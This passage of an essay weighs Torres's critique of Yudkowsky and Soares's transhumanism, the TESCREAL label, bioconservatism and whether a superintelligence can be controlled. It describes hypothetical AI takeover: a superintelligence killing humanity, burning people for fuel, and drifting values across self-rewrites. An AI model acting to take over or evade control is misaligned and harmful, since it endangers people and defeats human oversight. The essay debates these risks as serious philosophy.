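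Yudkowsky made the third remark in a debate with the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram. He said he was not worried about "being replaced by a better organism", but that the organism would not be better. The remark is probably in the roughly three-minute section of MLST's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024) listed as "Existential Risk and Species Succession".

### Whether Yudkowsky and Soares want to replace people

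Yudkowsky and Soares reject replacement by force. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page of their book's online supplement, they call wiping out humanity "a grotesque tragedy in its own right". They want people to one day build minds that surpass us, but they compare anyone who would kill those standing in the way of that future to a supervillain. They did not write the page in reply to Torres, but it contradicts the claim that they don't care whether our species goes extinct.

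It is harder to reconcile with what Yudkowsky told Faggella. He could say that killing everyone would be a tragedy but that a good enough future would outweigh it. This follows naturally from the impersonal view, but most people would find it monstrous. Torres is therefore wrong that human extinction doesn't matter to Yudkowsky, but right that he doesn't think preventing it must come before everything else.

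Yudkowsky replies that we don't face this trade, because people could instead wait and build superintelligence carefully, and because a superintelligence built now would be a terrible successor. It might not be conscious, and even if it were, it probably wouldn't want to fill the universe with flourishing minds. In the supplement, Soares tells a story about an AI that burns every human for fuel and then fills galaxies with elaborate puppet shows that nobody is there to watch.

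Someone with the same values but a higher opinion of AI might think that humanity could be traded for worthwhile successors. The supplement quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, asking whether it would be "so bad" if AIs took over and killed us all. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer Sutton both that the successors would be worthless and that killing people is wrong. Only the second argument would still apply if the successors turned out to be wonderful.

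A transhumanist can also reply that enhancement need not displace anyone, because people who don't want it can stay as they are. In support, Ćirković notes that bacteria did not die out when more complex cells appeared, and that birds flourished alongside mammals. He also says that most living transhumanists do not consider the extinction of ordinary humans necessary, unavoidable or desirable.

His examples show that new forms of life don't have to eliminate old ones, but people have driven many species extinct. Ćirković goes too far when he uses the same argument to dismiss warnings about AI as bordering on hysteria. In the 2023 question session, Yudkowsky said he did not expect a superintelligence to keep us as we keep cows, because we need cows to turn grass into meat and can't yet design anything better. A superintelligence could improve on natural selection's designs, so it wouldn't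 need us that way.

Much the same would be true of posthumans with superhuman technology, so unenhanced people would depend on their goodwill. A promise that everyone may remain human is therefore worth little unless it includes somewhere to live, freedom to have children and some protection in case the posthumans later change their minds. Yudkowsky's remarks about children and the park leave the first two in doubt.

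### How open the public case is

Torres accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of hiding their transhumanism from readers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title has no time limit, and Torres quotes a passage where they say humanity "could still decide not to build" superintelligence. Most readers would take this to mean that nobody should ever build it. Torres contrasts the passage with the footnote where their institute says that never building such systems would be tragic.

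Yudkowsky and Soares are much more open in the online supplement. They write that humanity should build superintelligence "someday" and that they both dream of "wonderful transhumanist futures". They say they left their concern for non-human minds out of the main text because they didn't think it was important to the book's core argument, and because most people simply don't want a rogue machine to kill them and their families.

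They are right about the core argument. The authors' hopes for the distant future don't affect whether a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, including both Kass's admirers and Yudkowsky's. But the book also asks the public to support a worldwide ban. Someone who wants superintelligence never to exist might campaign for that ban and discover years later that its best-known advocates wanted to lift it. A paragraph in the book explaining this would have prevented the misunderstanding.

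Still, "hide" is too strong. Torres's evidence comes from published interviews and an institute's public report, and Yudkowsky has advocated transhumanism in print for decades. Torres also says the two men want superintelligence "as quickly as possible", but in the supplement they advise backing off from it for the foreseeable future.

Torres's complaint about the word "humanity" is more accurate. Even in the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares hope for a future in which "humans (or our descendants)" live alongside new civilisations. That wording leaves open whether anyone like us would be there.

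### The TESCREAL label

Torres, a former longtermist, sees Yudkowsky and Soares as part of a larger movement. Torres and the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping sets of ideas: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect people to create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon, and cosmists, much like extropians, want many kinds of posthuman minds to settle space. Rationalism here means the community Yudkowsky founded to improve how people reason. Effective altruists try to find the ways to do the most good, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future.

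Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, concedes that the label can help outsiders see what people in Silicon Valley take for granted. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying AI causes deaths, while Yudkowsky thinks that building it now would kill everyone. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange and that our descendants should spread among the stars. Brennan compares them to America's two main parties, which disagree about nearly everything, though a medieval peasant would notice that both believe in elections and free speech.

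Brennan mainly objects that Torres treats people who hold one of these beliefs as if they held them all. An effective altruist can fear AI without wanting to become posthuman. The label also makes it easy to miss that Andreessen and Yudkowsky take opposite sides on whether to build superintelligence now, and that Torres is closer to Yudkowsky on this question.

Torres finds these movements dangerous partly because their members take repugnant thought experiments seriously. Brennan answers that moral philosophers do this all the time to test their principles, and seldom act on the results. That is a fair defence of Yudkowsky's answer to Faggella, which was about an imaginary case. But Brennan admits that rationalists and effective altruists are unusual because they do act on some of their conclusions, and that the danger comes from this. Brennan also gives a good reason to refuse the trade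 even if it seemed available. Human reasoning is fallible, so anyone who becomes convinced that a genocide is justified is far more likely to be wrong than right.

Torres has criticised Yudkowsky for accepting a risk of nuclear war to enforce a ban on AI. Brennan points out that Torres also supports a moratorium, perhaps a permanent one. Brennan doubts that anyone could enforce it without threatening military force. A permanent ban would need that threat for longer than a temporary one.

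Brennan is less fair in describing Torres's position as a complete rejection of technological progress. In earlier writing, Torres did call for slowing or halting further innovation, and Brennan reasonably asks what would then happen to premature babies who depend on machines. But in the 2025 article, Torres wants to spend the money going into AI (about $1.5 trillion that year, by one estimate) on health care, ending poverty and repairing ecosystems. Most of those projects would need new technology.

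### Whether the old bioconservatives have gone

Ćirković argues that the kind of resistance Kass and Fukuyama offered is mostly over, and that today's hostility to transhumanism comes from "a wholly different worldview". He bases this on the two books he reviews. In *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023), the critic Adam Kirsch compares transhumanists with environmental thinkers who would welcome a world without people, and looks for a humanist position between them. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science journalist Adam Becker attacks the ambitions of Silicon Valley billionaires and argues that our worst problems need social rather than technological solutions.

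Ćirković does not discuss Torres, who partly fits his description. Torres objects to what the article calls "extractive techno-capitalism" and writes about ecosystems and animals, subjects that hardly figured in Kass's case against enhancement. Despite these political differences, Torres wants us to value our species "as an end in itself", which is close to what the older critics believed.

Transhumanists now have opponents on the left as well as the right. Religious and conservative critics are still active. Some of them signed the Statement on Superintelligence, and Ćirković himself spends several pages answering Charles Rubin, who was writing against transhumanism in the 2000s and reviewed Kirsch's book in 2023.

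### Whether control is impossible

Torres gives two reasons for a permanent ban. The first is that nobody could keep a superintelligence under control. Torres quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares the task to building a perpetual motion machine. A system that keeps learning and rewriting its own code would need a "perpetual safety device" to guarantee that every new version was as safe as the last.

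The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because perpetual motion violates a law of physics and nobody has established a similar law that rules out safe machines. But Yampolskiy is right that small risks add up. If each rewrite had a 1 in 1,000 chance of going fatally wrong, the system would have about a 37 percent chance of getting through 1,000 rewrites safely and less than a 1 percent chance of getting through 5,000.

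That calculation assumes the risk never falls. If it started at 1 in 1,000 and halved with each rewrite, the total risk would stay below 0.2 percent however long the process went on. The risk might fall because a system with good aims would try to pass them on to its successors, and would get better at checking that it had. It might also stay the same or rise, since each new version would be more complicated than the last. Even if Torres is right that Yudkowsky and Soares give no convincing reason to believe alignment is possible in principle, that does not show it is impossible.

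Torres also says that safety research aims to let the builders of a superintelligence control it. Yudkowsky and Soares want something slightly different. They write in the If Anyone Builds It supplement that a "tightly controlled future" does not appeal to them, and that the ultimate goal might be to step back and let other minds develop freely. A machine that nobody could control might still be kind, but if its values could drift as it rewrote itself, we could not rely on its kindness any more than on our control of it.

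For now, this disagreement makes little practical difference. While nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, a permanent ban and a ban that lasts until somebody does would forbid the same projects. If Torres is right that alignment is impossible, the second ban would be permanent too. The two would differ only if researchers found strong evidence that alignment works, and the case for impossibility would then be much weaker. The argument that alignment is impossible also requires no premise about human nature, so a transhumanist could accept it and still defend human enhancement.

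### Whether the species must be preserved

The second reason, according to Torres, is that achieving Yudkowsky's utopia would itself bring about our extinction, even if people solved alignment and could control a superintelligence.

A controllable superintelligence would do what its controllers wanted, which need not be Yudkowsky's utopia. If they agreed with Torres, they could tell it to protect ordinary humans and restore the Earth's ecosystems. Torres's fear is therefore about who would be in control. This worry is serious, since a few companies or governments might make the choice for everyone, but it supports broad public control of the project more directly than it supports a permanent ban.

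Torres also has to explain what would be wrong with terminal extinction if nobody were killed or coerced. Suppose that over ten thousand years each family chose to have enhanced children, until no ordinary humans were left. G. A. Cohen's principle about preserving valuable things suggests that something of value might be lost. But a government could prevent that loss only by making some people remain unenhanced, or have unenhanced children, for the sake of the species.

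That would restrict gene editing as well as AI, because parents could bring about the same result over many generations without superintelligence. Torres's second reason therefore shares a premise with bioconservatism. If applied consistently, it would also rule out some of the enhancement that Yudkowsky and Soares want. They can't use it to strengthen their case for a halt without giving up part of their transhumanism.

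Under a more limited version, a society could let people enhance themselves while guaranteeing that anyone who wished could live on Earth as an ordinary human and raise ordinary children. The species would then end only if everyone freely gave it up. Yudkowsky could accept this guarantee, but he would have to treat his doubts about having human children as a private moral opinion and leave the decision to parents.
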